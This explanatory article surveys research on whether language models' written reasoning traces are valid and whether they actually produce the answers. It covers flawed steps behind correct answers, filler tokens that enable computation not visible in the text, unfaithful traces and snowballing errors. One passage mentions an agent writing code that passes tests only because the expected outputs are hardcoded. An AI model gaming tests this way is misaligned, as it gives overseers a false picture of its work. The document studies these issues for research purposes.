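Suppose a model has no valid way to solve a problem, but its invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer in 5% of attempts. Over 64 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If one correct answer is enough for credit, the model will almost certainly be credited with solving the problem, even though it cannot produce a sound solution.

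Wang and colleagues compared pass@N on AIME with best-of-N, in which a reward model picks one of the N solutions and only that one counts. Pass@N scored far higher when only final answers were checked, but its lead was much smaller when people also checked the reasoning, because many of the extra successes were false positives. Best-of-N did not eliminate false positives, and the gap between the automatic and hand-checked scores persisted as N increased.

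Mang and colleagues went much further, giving Qwen3-4B, the small model they had trained on final answers alone, 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024. For 26.7% of the problems, at least one attempt reached the right answer through sound reasoning. Checking only the answers gave a score 31.2 percentage points higher, or about 58%. So for more than half of the problems the model appeared to solve, none of the 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning.

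Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning in that experiment. Its verdicts matched those of human experts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.90. But if the tested model makes many flawed attempts at a problem, Gemini is more likely to pass at least one by mistake, and a single pass is enough for the problem to count. The 26.7% could therefore be too high.

### Engineering problems

Checking steps by hand is slow, so few studies cover many recent models. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) automated part of the checking, and a later version of the paper covers models from 2026. Domain experts wrote 150 templates for engineering problems. Each template is a short program that generates a question with realistic numbers and calculates every intermediate quantity. Eleven models each answered 2,250 questions.

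One of the checks recomputes each calculation it can parse in a solution, using the numbers printed there, and flags the printed result if it is not the correctly rounded value. The table shows six of the eleven models, and its third column gives the share of correct answers with at least one flagged calculation.

| Model | Answer score | Correct answers flagged | Calculations read per response |
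|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 14.7% | 3.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same answer score, but the check flagged Claude's correct answers about 24 times as often. This may be partly because Claude shows more of its arithmetic, so there are more steps to flag. Qwen3-235B-2507 has the highest rate and also shows by far the most calculations. Because a model that wrote down only its final answer would have a rate of zero, these rates are not a ranking of how well the models reason.

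Most flags are real errors. An expert reviewed 189 of them and confirmed 171. The researchers also tested whether models were flagged only because they carried extra digits that they did not print, which explained just 0.4% of the flags on correct answers. Many of the errors could still be tiny, since a result that is wrong only in its last digit also gets a flag.

The check also misses many wrong steps. In a separate set of solutions that experts labelled step by step, it found only about 43% of those behind correct answers. It also reads only the written solution, not the reasoning that many models return separately. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the median response was 3,060 tokens long and the median separate reasoning was 2,380 tokens. The 0.6% therefore applies to a fairly short write-up at the end of a much longer process, and abandoned attempts and repaired mistakes are more likely to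 be in the unchecked reasoning.

The experts also labelled the errors in 300 solutions by five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found 178 wrong steps behind correct answers, of which 175 were calculation slips. In the competition problems that Mang and colleagues studied, by contrast, unchecked conditions and unproven assumptions were common. An exam-style engineering question usually requires the model to choose a known formula and put numbers into it, so there are fewer chances to leave a gap in a proof.

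The experts also judged whether each solution's reasoning was sound overall, and their judgments nearly always matched whether the answer was right. By this more lenient standard, very few correct answers were false positives.

Extended reasoning seems to reduce wrong steps. When the researchers turned on reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini, its rate of flagged correct answers roughly halved, and most of the flags for the larger GPT-5.4 also disappeared.

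### Medicine, other languages and agents

Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so g starts at about 0.25 before allowing for harmless errors. In 2024, Jin and colleagues documented cases in which a model answered medical image questions correctly but gave a flawed rationale. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a language model for medical reasoning, describes correct answers with flawed reasoning as widespread in medical AI and warns that high diagnostic accuracy can create a dangerous illusion of competence. A doctor who reads the rationale to decide whether to trust the diagnosis could be misled even when the diagnosis is right.

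The language of the question also matters. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. They translated each reasoning trace into English and removed the final answer. Another model, Llama 4 Scout, then chose the option that the trace supported or marked the trace as inconclusive. The researchers counted a trace as inconsistent if this choice differed from the original model's answer.

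Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.1% of traces were inconsistent in English and 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean. These figures include traces with wrong answers, which were inconsistent much more often. For correct answers alone, the estimated rate is roughly 0.6% to 2% in English and 6% to 9% in Korean, based on the overall figures, each model's accuracy, and its rate on wrong answers.

Unlike the mathematical studies, this test measures whether a trace's statements point to the option the model chose, regardless of whether they are true. A trace full of false historical claims can pass, and a trace of only true statements fails if they do not settle the question. The rates therefore do not estimate how often a correct answer has a false step behind it.

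The difference between languages is also less certain than it looks. Ovalle and colleagues compared the choices of the judge, Llama 4 Scout, with those of human annotators on 24 traces, and they matched in only 62.5% of cases. That much error alone could easily produce an inconsistency rate of a few percent. The comparison could still hold if the judge made the same mistakes in every language, but only the non-English traces were translated, and a bad translation can make sound reasoning look unsupported.

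Agents are language models that act through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so their steps include actions as well as statements. Mang and colleagues mention the example of code that passes its tests only because the expected outputs are written into it.

Tools can also prevent errors. Gull and colleagues let two models run Python code. GPT-5.4 mini used it on 18% of the questions, and the rate of flagged arithmetic behind its correct answers fell. Claude Sonnet 5 used it on 66%. Neither model's answer score changed by more than 0.05. The experiment involved short calculations, so it provides little evidence about how often an agent completes a long task through faulty steps.

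### The strongest models

For the most capable models, the evidence comes from small samples. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 mathematics problems. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%).

These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never through sound reasoning. The answers to such problems are unusually easy to reach without a sound argument. The samples are also too small for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 6% to 31% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 67% for o4-mini.

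For frontier models of 2026, the most direct figure is still the 16% that Yeadon and colleagues found with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% interval is about 11% to 22%, which is too narrow because the 154 solutions came from at most 79 questions, and solutions to the same question are not independent. The difference between this 16% and the 51.8% on Omni-MATH is not evidence that models have improved by a factor of three, because the subjects, the questions and the rules for counting errors all differ.

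A more precise figure would take a lot of expert time. To measure a rate of 5% to within two percentage points, researchers would need about 450 independent correct solutions from each model. Yeadon and colleagues had about 50 per model.

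## Do the written steps produce the answer?

A wrong step doesn't make the answer wrong if the model reaches the answer some other way. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. Some think the model works out its answer in the reasoning trace, while others think the text helps for reasons that have little to do with its content.

### Computing without writing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's activations, which are a long list of numbers, and can use the activations that lower layers computed for earlier tokens. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's output.

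A trace can therefore carry information both in its text, which the model can read at later steps, and in the activations behind that text, which may hold something the words don't mention. Suppose someone asks for the combined age of two presidents, and the model begins with "Let me think about this carefully." While it writes that sentence, its layers can retrieve both ages and add them, and the answer can draw on the result.

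Each layer can use only what lower layers have already computed, so the number of layers limits how many operations a model can do in a row in a single pass. Writing down an intermediate result avoids this limit because the new tokens enter at the first layer on the next pass, where the model can build on them. A meaningless token can't carry a result back to the first layer, but it adds its own activations at each layer, which let the model work on more parts of a problem at once.

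Extra text might also help without adding any useful computation. Careful working often comes before a correct answer in the training data, so text that looks like it could make a correct answer more likely even if the steps are wrong.

### Rows of dots

Researchers can look for hidden computation by replacing the chain with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to solve two hard algorithmic tasks this way. The networks could not solve the tasks when they had to answer immediately. The skill was difficult to teach, and dots gave no benefit on the longer problems when the training data also included worked chains tailored to each problem.

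Language models released before 2024 could not use filler either, but some newer ones can. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems without any working. It got 45% right, and 51% when filler such as a string of counting numbers came before the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on questions that involve adding two recalled facts, and dots raised it from 61% to 70% on a puzzle about the positions of letters. The dots helped only when they came after the question, as one would expect if the model uses them to work on the question.

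The same study, *Reading Between the Dots*, provides more direct evidence. The researchers took the stored activations at the filler positions for one question and put them into the model's run on another. This swapped the answers, so the computation behind them must have passed through tokens whose text is unrelated to the problem.

However, filler helps only on some tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-235B on three synthetic tasks. Every kind of filler helped the model count variables, but none helped with arithmetic. Lists of animals or colours cut its accuracy on multiplication from about 91% to almost zero. A shortage of computation can't explain that drop, and the researchers think some filler shifts the model into a different mode of behaviour. Filler never matched a normal chain of thought. In *Think Fast* (2026), filler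 had practically no effect on average across a range of benchmarks, although repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models somewhat.

The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that filler adds parallel computation, which is less powerful than the sequential computation a chain of thought adds. This likely explains the modest gains. Hidden work could supply a recalled fact or a short sum in the middle of a trace, so a model might write a bad justification next to the right value, but hidden work is a poor explanation for how a model gets the result of a long derivation.

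### Mazes with a checkable trace

Unlike dots, a real trace has content. To test whether that content matters, researchers need to know whether the trace is valid, which usually takes expert judgement. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every line.

The task was to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a 30 × 30 grid with walls. Each training example contained the maze, a trace of a search algorithm called A\*, and the path. A\* keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored from. Each open cell's total is the number of steps from the start plus an estimate of the steps remaining, and A\* next explores from the cell with the lowest total. The estimate ignores walls, so a cell three columns and two rows from the goal counts as five steps away. If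 the path from the start to that cell is four steps long, its total is nine. The trace records every cell that A\* adds to the list or finishes with.

The checking program replays these operations in order. It rejects a trace if, for example, the model explores a wall, finishes with a cell that was never on the list, or gives a path other than the one the trace leads to. The path does not have to be the shortest.

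The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and each trained on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on mazes without loops and others on grids with randomly placed walls. For the "swapped" versions, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the A\* trace of a different maze. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved, with the share of those solutions that had a valid trace in brackets.

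| Training mazes | Training traces | No loops | No loops, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% (97.7%) | 54.0% (92.0%) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% (0%) | 52.6% (0%) | 11.7% (0%) | 0.2% (0%) |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% (89.0%) | 19.9% (85.4%) | 62.1% (85.2%) | 56.2% (81.1%) |
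| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% (0%) | 29.0% (0%) | 95.4% (0%) | 89.1% (0%) |

Even with correct traces in training, the random-wall model wrote an invalid trace before 18.9% of its correct paths on the kind of maze it was trained on. Validity also fell on longer problems in a separate experiment, where a model was trained on 50,000 mazes with A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Its traces were valid for 87.9% of its correct solutions on new mazes in that range, but for only 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

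The check rejects a whole trace for one bad operation, so a rejected trace may be almost entirely right, and its one mistake may be as harmless as the wrong number in the min() puzzle. These figures alone therefore don't show that the models ignored their traces.

The results with swapped traces are harder to dismiss. Models trained on these traces never wrote a valid one, and their traces generally described a search through some other maze. They still solved about as many loop-free mazes as the models trained on correct traces, and the random-wall version solved far more caves and random-wall mazes. A second training run from different starting weights gave the same ordering for the random-wall models. Accuracy dropped when only a small share of the training traces were swapped, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the traces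 matters more than correctness.

They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(correct | T + A) > P(correct | T)

This formula doesn't require A to be true or even readable. It describes the benefit but doesn't explain it. The extra tokens may let the model work out the path in its activations. Because the path is a long list of moves, the model can also do part of the work one move at a time as it writes the answer.

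Trace length was also an unreliable guide to difficulty. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the correlation between the lengths of its traces and the true A\* traces was 0.40 on mazes of the same kind and 0.02 on random-wall mazes. In a companion experiment, it solved only 5 of 100 trivial grids with no maze, and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

### What reinforcement learning did to the traces

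The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. The models made several attempts at each problem, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

After extra training, the accuracy of the random-wall model with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying accuracy by this share shows that the model solved about 46% of all mazes with a valid trace before the extra training and 39% afterwards. The share of all mazes it solved with an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%, which accounts for the entire gain in accuracy.

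The loop-free model's accuracy on loop-free mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while its share of valid traces stayed at around 98%. Reinforcement learning therefore raised accuracy while lowering validity in only one of the study's two models trained on correct traces.

### The same test on a larger model

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model with about twenty times as many parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces in plain English. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone. It did better with correct traces than with swapped traces on all five types of maze tested. It did worse with swapped traces than with paths alone on four of the five types, and on the fifth it solved less than 1% after either kind of training.

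Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because Qwen improved greatly after training on swapped traces. But training on paths alone helped as much or more on most mazes, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to assume that the most striking result from the small models applies to larger ones.

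After Qwen was trained on correct traces, every correct path it found in loop-free mazes came after a valid trace. In caves, which were unlike its training mazes, only 33.7% of its correct paths did.

### Learning from chains with wrong answers

Maze traces are unusual because they follow a fixed algorithm. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with ordinary written reasoning. They trained open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on solutions written by people or on chains from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. Some sets contained only chains with correct final answers, and others only chains with wrong ones.

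On grade-school problems from GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on reasoning chains with correct answers, and 40% after training on chains with wrong answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 17%, 23% and 19%, respectively. Each figure is the best test score from any point in training, which inflates all of them, and the GSM8K training sets had only 594 examples each.

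One explanation is that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own output. To test this, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase human solutions to MATH problems without changing the argument. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%.

The rival explanation is that a chain with a wrong answer still contains many correct steps. When the researchers read ten such chains from Gemma-2-27B-IT, six had only minor problems. Of ten chains with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It described overlapping cases and counted the ways to choose one remaining course from three where it should have counted the ways to choose two. Both counts are 3, so its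 total of 9 was correct.

A further experiment supports this second explanation. The researchers generated chains that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these and chains with correct answers. Its score on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed chains to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were, which is below the 12% it scored before this training. The training sets were all about equally predictable to the model beforehand, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain the fall.

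Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% when trained on chains that ended in correct answers and 16% when trained on chains that ended in wrong ones. A few mistakes in the training chains may do little harm, but the content of the steps affects what the model learns.

### Steps with little effect on the answer

Training experiments don't show whether a trained model uses a particular step. To measure that, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, 2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They cut the trace off right after the step and added the words "The final result is", so the model had to answer at once. They measured confidence in the answer the model gives after its full chain, whether or not that answer is correct.

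They tested each step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed. The first test shows whether the model needs the step when everything else is in place. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to its answer without reliable support. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

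Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are altered. The effects are 0.02 and 0.40, so the score, which is their average, is 0.21.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is close to zero. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's chains preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

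But a low score can have other causes. The model may not yet be able to answer at an early step, so changing that step makes no immediate difference even if later steps build on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tended to score higher. Deleting steps can mislead in a similar way. If a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 340, then 68, then 408, deleting the first two numbers after 408 is written can leave the answer unchanged even if the model needed them to reach it. The researchers describe their measure as approximate and say it may miss some causal routes. Planting an error in a step and letting the model continue is a more direct test of whether later steps depend on that step.

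Some of the low-scoring steps were checks. One test looked at cases where a model made mistakes, then wrote a correct check, and still gave the wrong answer. The researchers derived a fixed pattern by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the model's activations at the check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. In the recovered cases, the model had written a correct check but had not been using it.

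A false step can also reflect real activity inside the model. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when a step contained a factual error, the type of operation in it could still be read from Qwen3-8B's activations almost as clearly as in steps without one. This suggests that the model can carry out the kind of operation it describes and still get it wrong. It does not mean that the model had the correct result internally.

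### Sound steps before a wrong answer

A model can write only correct steps and still give a wrong answer, so the text doesn't fully determine the answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports such cases. Its Novel Operator Test uses logical operators, some with invented names, such as "ZENT", which gives True when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model receives a table that defines the operator and has to evaluate a chain such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D.

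Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong when the chain had seven operations. In all 31, it evaluated every step correctly, reached True, and then gave False as its answer. When the researchers showed these traces to Claude in new conversations and asked for the value in the last step, it answered correctly every time. GPT-4o did so for 30 of the 31. In another set of 300 problems, a prompt that made Claude look up each step in the table reduced errors from 34 to none.

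The cause is unclear. Rao and colleagues suggest that Claude starts to have trouble extracting the answer at seven operations, but Claude did much better with eight, nine and ten. Familiarity may matter, since Claude made ten errors on ZENT with seven operations and none on the standard operator XOR, which has the same truth table. The standard prompt also included an instruction to answer only True or False, so the steps Claude wrote out were not requested. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors at this length.

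Some of the small maze models behaved similarly. In about 8% of responses from the loop-free model with correct traces, the trace followed the rules of A\* but the final path did not match it. These cases show that a valid trace does not guarantee a matching answer.

### Problems that force the work into the text

Some problems exceed the limit of a model's hidden computation. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on sequential tasks, replacing the chain with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler or a repeat of the question, reduces accuracy to the best that a computation of fixed depth can achieve. On the most sequential tasks, that is no better than chance. These results hold for every transformer, however it was trained.

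The proofs concern tasks like tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles. In the experiments, small transformers with a chain of thought solved such problems at every length, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased the chain. Open-weight reasoning models also fell to the baseline without their chains.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to estimate a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. If a task needs a computation longer than a model's opaque serial depth, the model has to do part of it through the text it writes.

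Theoretical limits can be very loose, though. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an earlier theorem as motivation. The theorem defines a bandwidth B as the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up earlier tokens) times the size of each head times the numerical precision. Failure on certain tasks of depth L is guaranteed when B ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the input. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit precision, B is 65,536. Even for L = 1, n would have to be at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens, for the guarantee to apply. A similar limit may matter at ordinary lengths, but that hypothesis needs experimental support.

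The proofs also don't show whether every sentence in a chain is true. A model could record the order of the cups correctly and surround it with false remarks. But a single mistake in the recorded order that the model carries forward must give the wrong final order, because two different orders always stay different under the same shuffles. In the min() puzzle, by contrast, almost any number gives the same result.

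### The dispute over "reasoning"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on the maze experiments, argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that words like "reasoning" and "thinking" give users false confidence in what a model writes. They object to treating intermediate tokens as an explanation that a user can rely on. They point out that training typically checks the answer and offers no guarantee about the trace, and that formal checks have found correct solutions after invalid traces. They accept that the tokens improve performance, and they don't object to research on how they do so.

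They also discuss the "aha" that sometimes appears in traces. A person may say "aha" after a sudden change of mind, but for the model the only difference on the next pass is one more token in the text. This argument is weaker than the experimental one, because a useful intermediate result also reaches the next pass as a few more tokens. That "aha" is only text therefore doesn't show that it is useless.

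In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati hypothesizes that models instead perform "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the extra tokens make it easier to retrieve a suitable solution. He compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory. The hypothesis fits the swapped mazes, but it fits the shuffling tasks less well, because accuracy there depends on what the chain contains.

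Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a less sweeping view in the same article. She says reasoning models do perform better, but their text isn't necessarily faithful and much of it can be removed. She thinks this matters because people need right answers for the right reasons to trust the systems, though she allows that a black box can still be useful.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that an Apple study in which reasoning models collapsed on harder puzzles was wrong. He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. His objection doesn't address the maze experiments or the measurements of individual steps. Bubeck also says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and cites its solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Success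 on a hard problem is good evidence of capability, and the serial-depth argument gives some reason to think that the text mattered, but that success doesn't show which steps the model used.

### From small models to frontier systems

The maze models show that transformers can learn to benefit from traces whose content has nothing to do with the problem, but not how often commercial models do this. The maze models use their 944 tokens for a single task, whereas a large model has learned from a great deal of text in which the meaning of a step usually affects what follows. The experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests that this difference is important.

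Zhao and colleagues tested for low-impact steps in open-weight models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, but size alone did not predict the share. The main tests used mathematics problems, some of which a large model may solve with little or no written working. The share of low-impact steps could be lower on problems that need a long chain of results, each depending on earlier ones.

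Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests on the leading commercial systems because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of their reasoning models. Even for the unit distance problem, OpenAI released only a summary of the chain, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The summary can help a mathematician follow the argument, but nobody can use it to measure which original steps influenced the answer.

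## When does an early error reach the answer?

An error near the start of a trace reaches the answer if later steps rely on it and the model never repairs it. In a longer trace, the error can spread to more steps, but the model also has more chances to repair it.

### A simple model of errors and repairs

If each step has a probability e of being wrong and the model never repairs an error, the chance that a chain of n steps is error-free is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.02, 82% of 10-step chains are error-free, but only 13% of 100-step chains are. If every error made the answer wrong, a model that got 98% of its steps right would fail most long problems.

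Now suppose that a chain in error has a probability r of returning to a correct state at each step. If a share p of chains is in error, then (1 − p)e of all chains go wrong at the next step and pr recover. In the long run these two flows balance:

(1 − p)e = pr, so p = e / (e + r)

With e = 0.02 and r = 0.5, p is 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. With the same e, p rises to 17% when r = 0.1 and to 50% when r = 0.02.

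When r = 0.5, about 96% of 100-step chains end in a correct state, even though 87% of all chains contain at least one error. So most chains that end correctly include at least one wrong step.

The values 0.02 and 0.5 are only illustrations, and several of the formula's assumptions fail in practice. Some steps are harder than others, so e is not constant. One mistake can make the next more likely. Under the formula, every unrepaired error also makes the answer wrong, but in Lee and colleagues' graphs only 14.4% of the reasoning models' errors contributed to a wrong answer.

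The assumption that r stays constant matters most for early errors. If r is always 0.5, an error made ten steps before the end has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving (0.5¹⁰), while an error in the last step always survives. But if a model repairs an error within a few steps or not at all, an early error that lasts beyond those steps is permanent and can corrupt more of the trace than a late one.

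### Snowballing

An error snowballs when a model produces further false claims to fit it. Muru Zhang and colleagues described this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), after asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models tended to answer first and explain afterwards, so when they wrongly answered "no", they made up factors to support it. When asked about these false claims separately, the models identified most of them as wrong. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which should make this kind of error less common.

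In longer traces, an early error can still lead to more errors. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, questioned a reasoning model about RFCs, the technical documents that define how the internet works. Some of the questions contained about three false claims each. In 484 cases where the model gave a hallucinated answer, it adopted 26% of the planted claims, corrected 29% and rejected 45%. It also introduced about five false claims of its own per trace, and adopted 56% of those. In some traces, the model identified a planted claim as false but then made up facts that supported it anyway.

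These rates don't measure how often a false claim leads to a wrong answer, because the researchers selected cases with hallucinated answers. They do suggest that a model is less likely to reject its own false claims than those in the question.

Hesitation did not guarantee a correction either. The hallucinated traces contained seven to nine explicit reflections on average, compared with 4.4 in traces with correct answers. The researchers found that the model often reasoned its way into a false claim during these reflections. Harder questions could cause both the hesitation and the errors, so the comparison does not show that reflection causes errors.

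The researchers then edited traces at an early, middle or late point and let the model continue. Early edits changed more of the later reasoning. In the hallucinated traces, the model accepted 72% of the corrections, but the hallucination was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. By then the trace often contained other false claims that led to the same conclusion, or the model produced new ones.

### False facts in ordinary traces

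Researchers can find out how much naturally occurring errors matter by comparing traces that contain a false fact with traces that don't. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. These questions need little reasoning, but the model often recalls related facts before it answers. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it listed the earlier kings first.

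The researchers sampled 100 traces per question, extracted the facts and had Gemini check each one with a web search. They called a trace clean if every fact in it was true and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the answer was correct after 41.4% of clean traces and 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap could come from difficulty, since a model that knows little about a topic will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared hallucinated and clean traces within each question, using only questions with at least 10 of each. They plotted the share of correct answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones and fitted a line. If false facts had no effect, the line should have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86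 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes through the origin, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly 50% of the time after clean traces would be answered correctly 42% of the time after hallucinated ones.

Even this smaller gap may be partly due to sampling noise. A share estimated from a few traces is noisy, and noise in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line. If false facts had no effect, true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, and every question had 10 clean traces, the expected slope would be about 0.85 rather than 1. Ten was the minimum, so many questions probably had more, and the real distortion should be smaller. But the slopes alone are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

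Another result from the same study suggests a modest effect. Keeping only traces that recalled some facts raised the expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%. Also requiring all of those facts to be true raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%.

There is better evidence that recalled facts influence the answer in general. When Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model the extracted facts as part of the question, it did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. False facts can plausibly lead a model to a wrong answer in the same way.

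In descriptions of images, errors in the trace and the answer are much more closely linked. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, studied R1-Onevision-7B, an open-weight model that reasons in text about pictures. They measured how often its thinking and its answer mentioned things not in the picture, and found a correlation above 0.96 between the two rates. While writing its answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image and far more to its thinking. The researchers conclude that the hallucinations start in the thinking and spread to the answer.

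A confusing picture could cause errors in both the thinking and the answer, so the correlation does not establish that one error caused the other. The attention pattern shows that the answer could draw on the thinking, but it does not show that a particular false claim caused a false answer. An intervention by Ma and colleagues is more informative. They found that hallucinations were about five times as common in passages where the model made loose associations as in the rest of its thinking. When they discouraged poorly supported words in those passages, the hallucination rate fell by 30%.

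Image description is also unusual because the answer largely repeats what the model has already written in its thinking. If the model invents a dog there, the dog will probably appear in the description too, whereas a model solving a math problem can abandon a wrong calculation.

### Wrong first steps

Several findings suggest that a bad start is hard to overcome in long mathematical traces. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, since that word often marks a change of approach, and made the model answer straight after this step.

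The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average when that early answer was wrong than when it was right. The drop was 43% on hard problems and 33% on easier ones. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

However, an early answer can be wrong even if the first step contained no false statement, because the model may have started correctly but not finished. Some of the 40% therefore reflects incomplete reasoning rather than the effect of an error.

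To test the effect of errors more directly, Liao and colleagues took the summary from a correct solution and used it as the opening of a new trace. They removed the sentences that stated the final answer. In one version, they also changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it remained. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively". The DeepSeek model got 94.8% right after the unchanged summary and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

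These drops are large for such small changes, but the altered text still contained a wrong number where the answer should be. A model could fail this test by copying that number, without reasoning any further from it.

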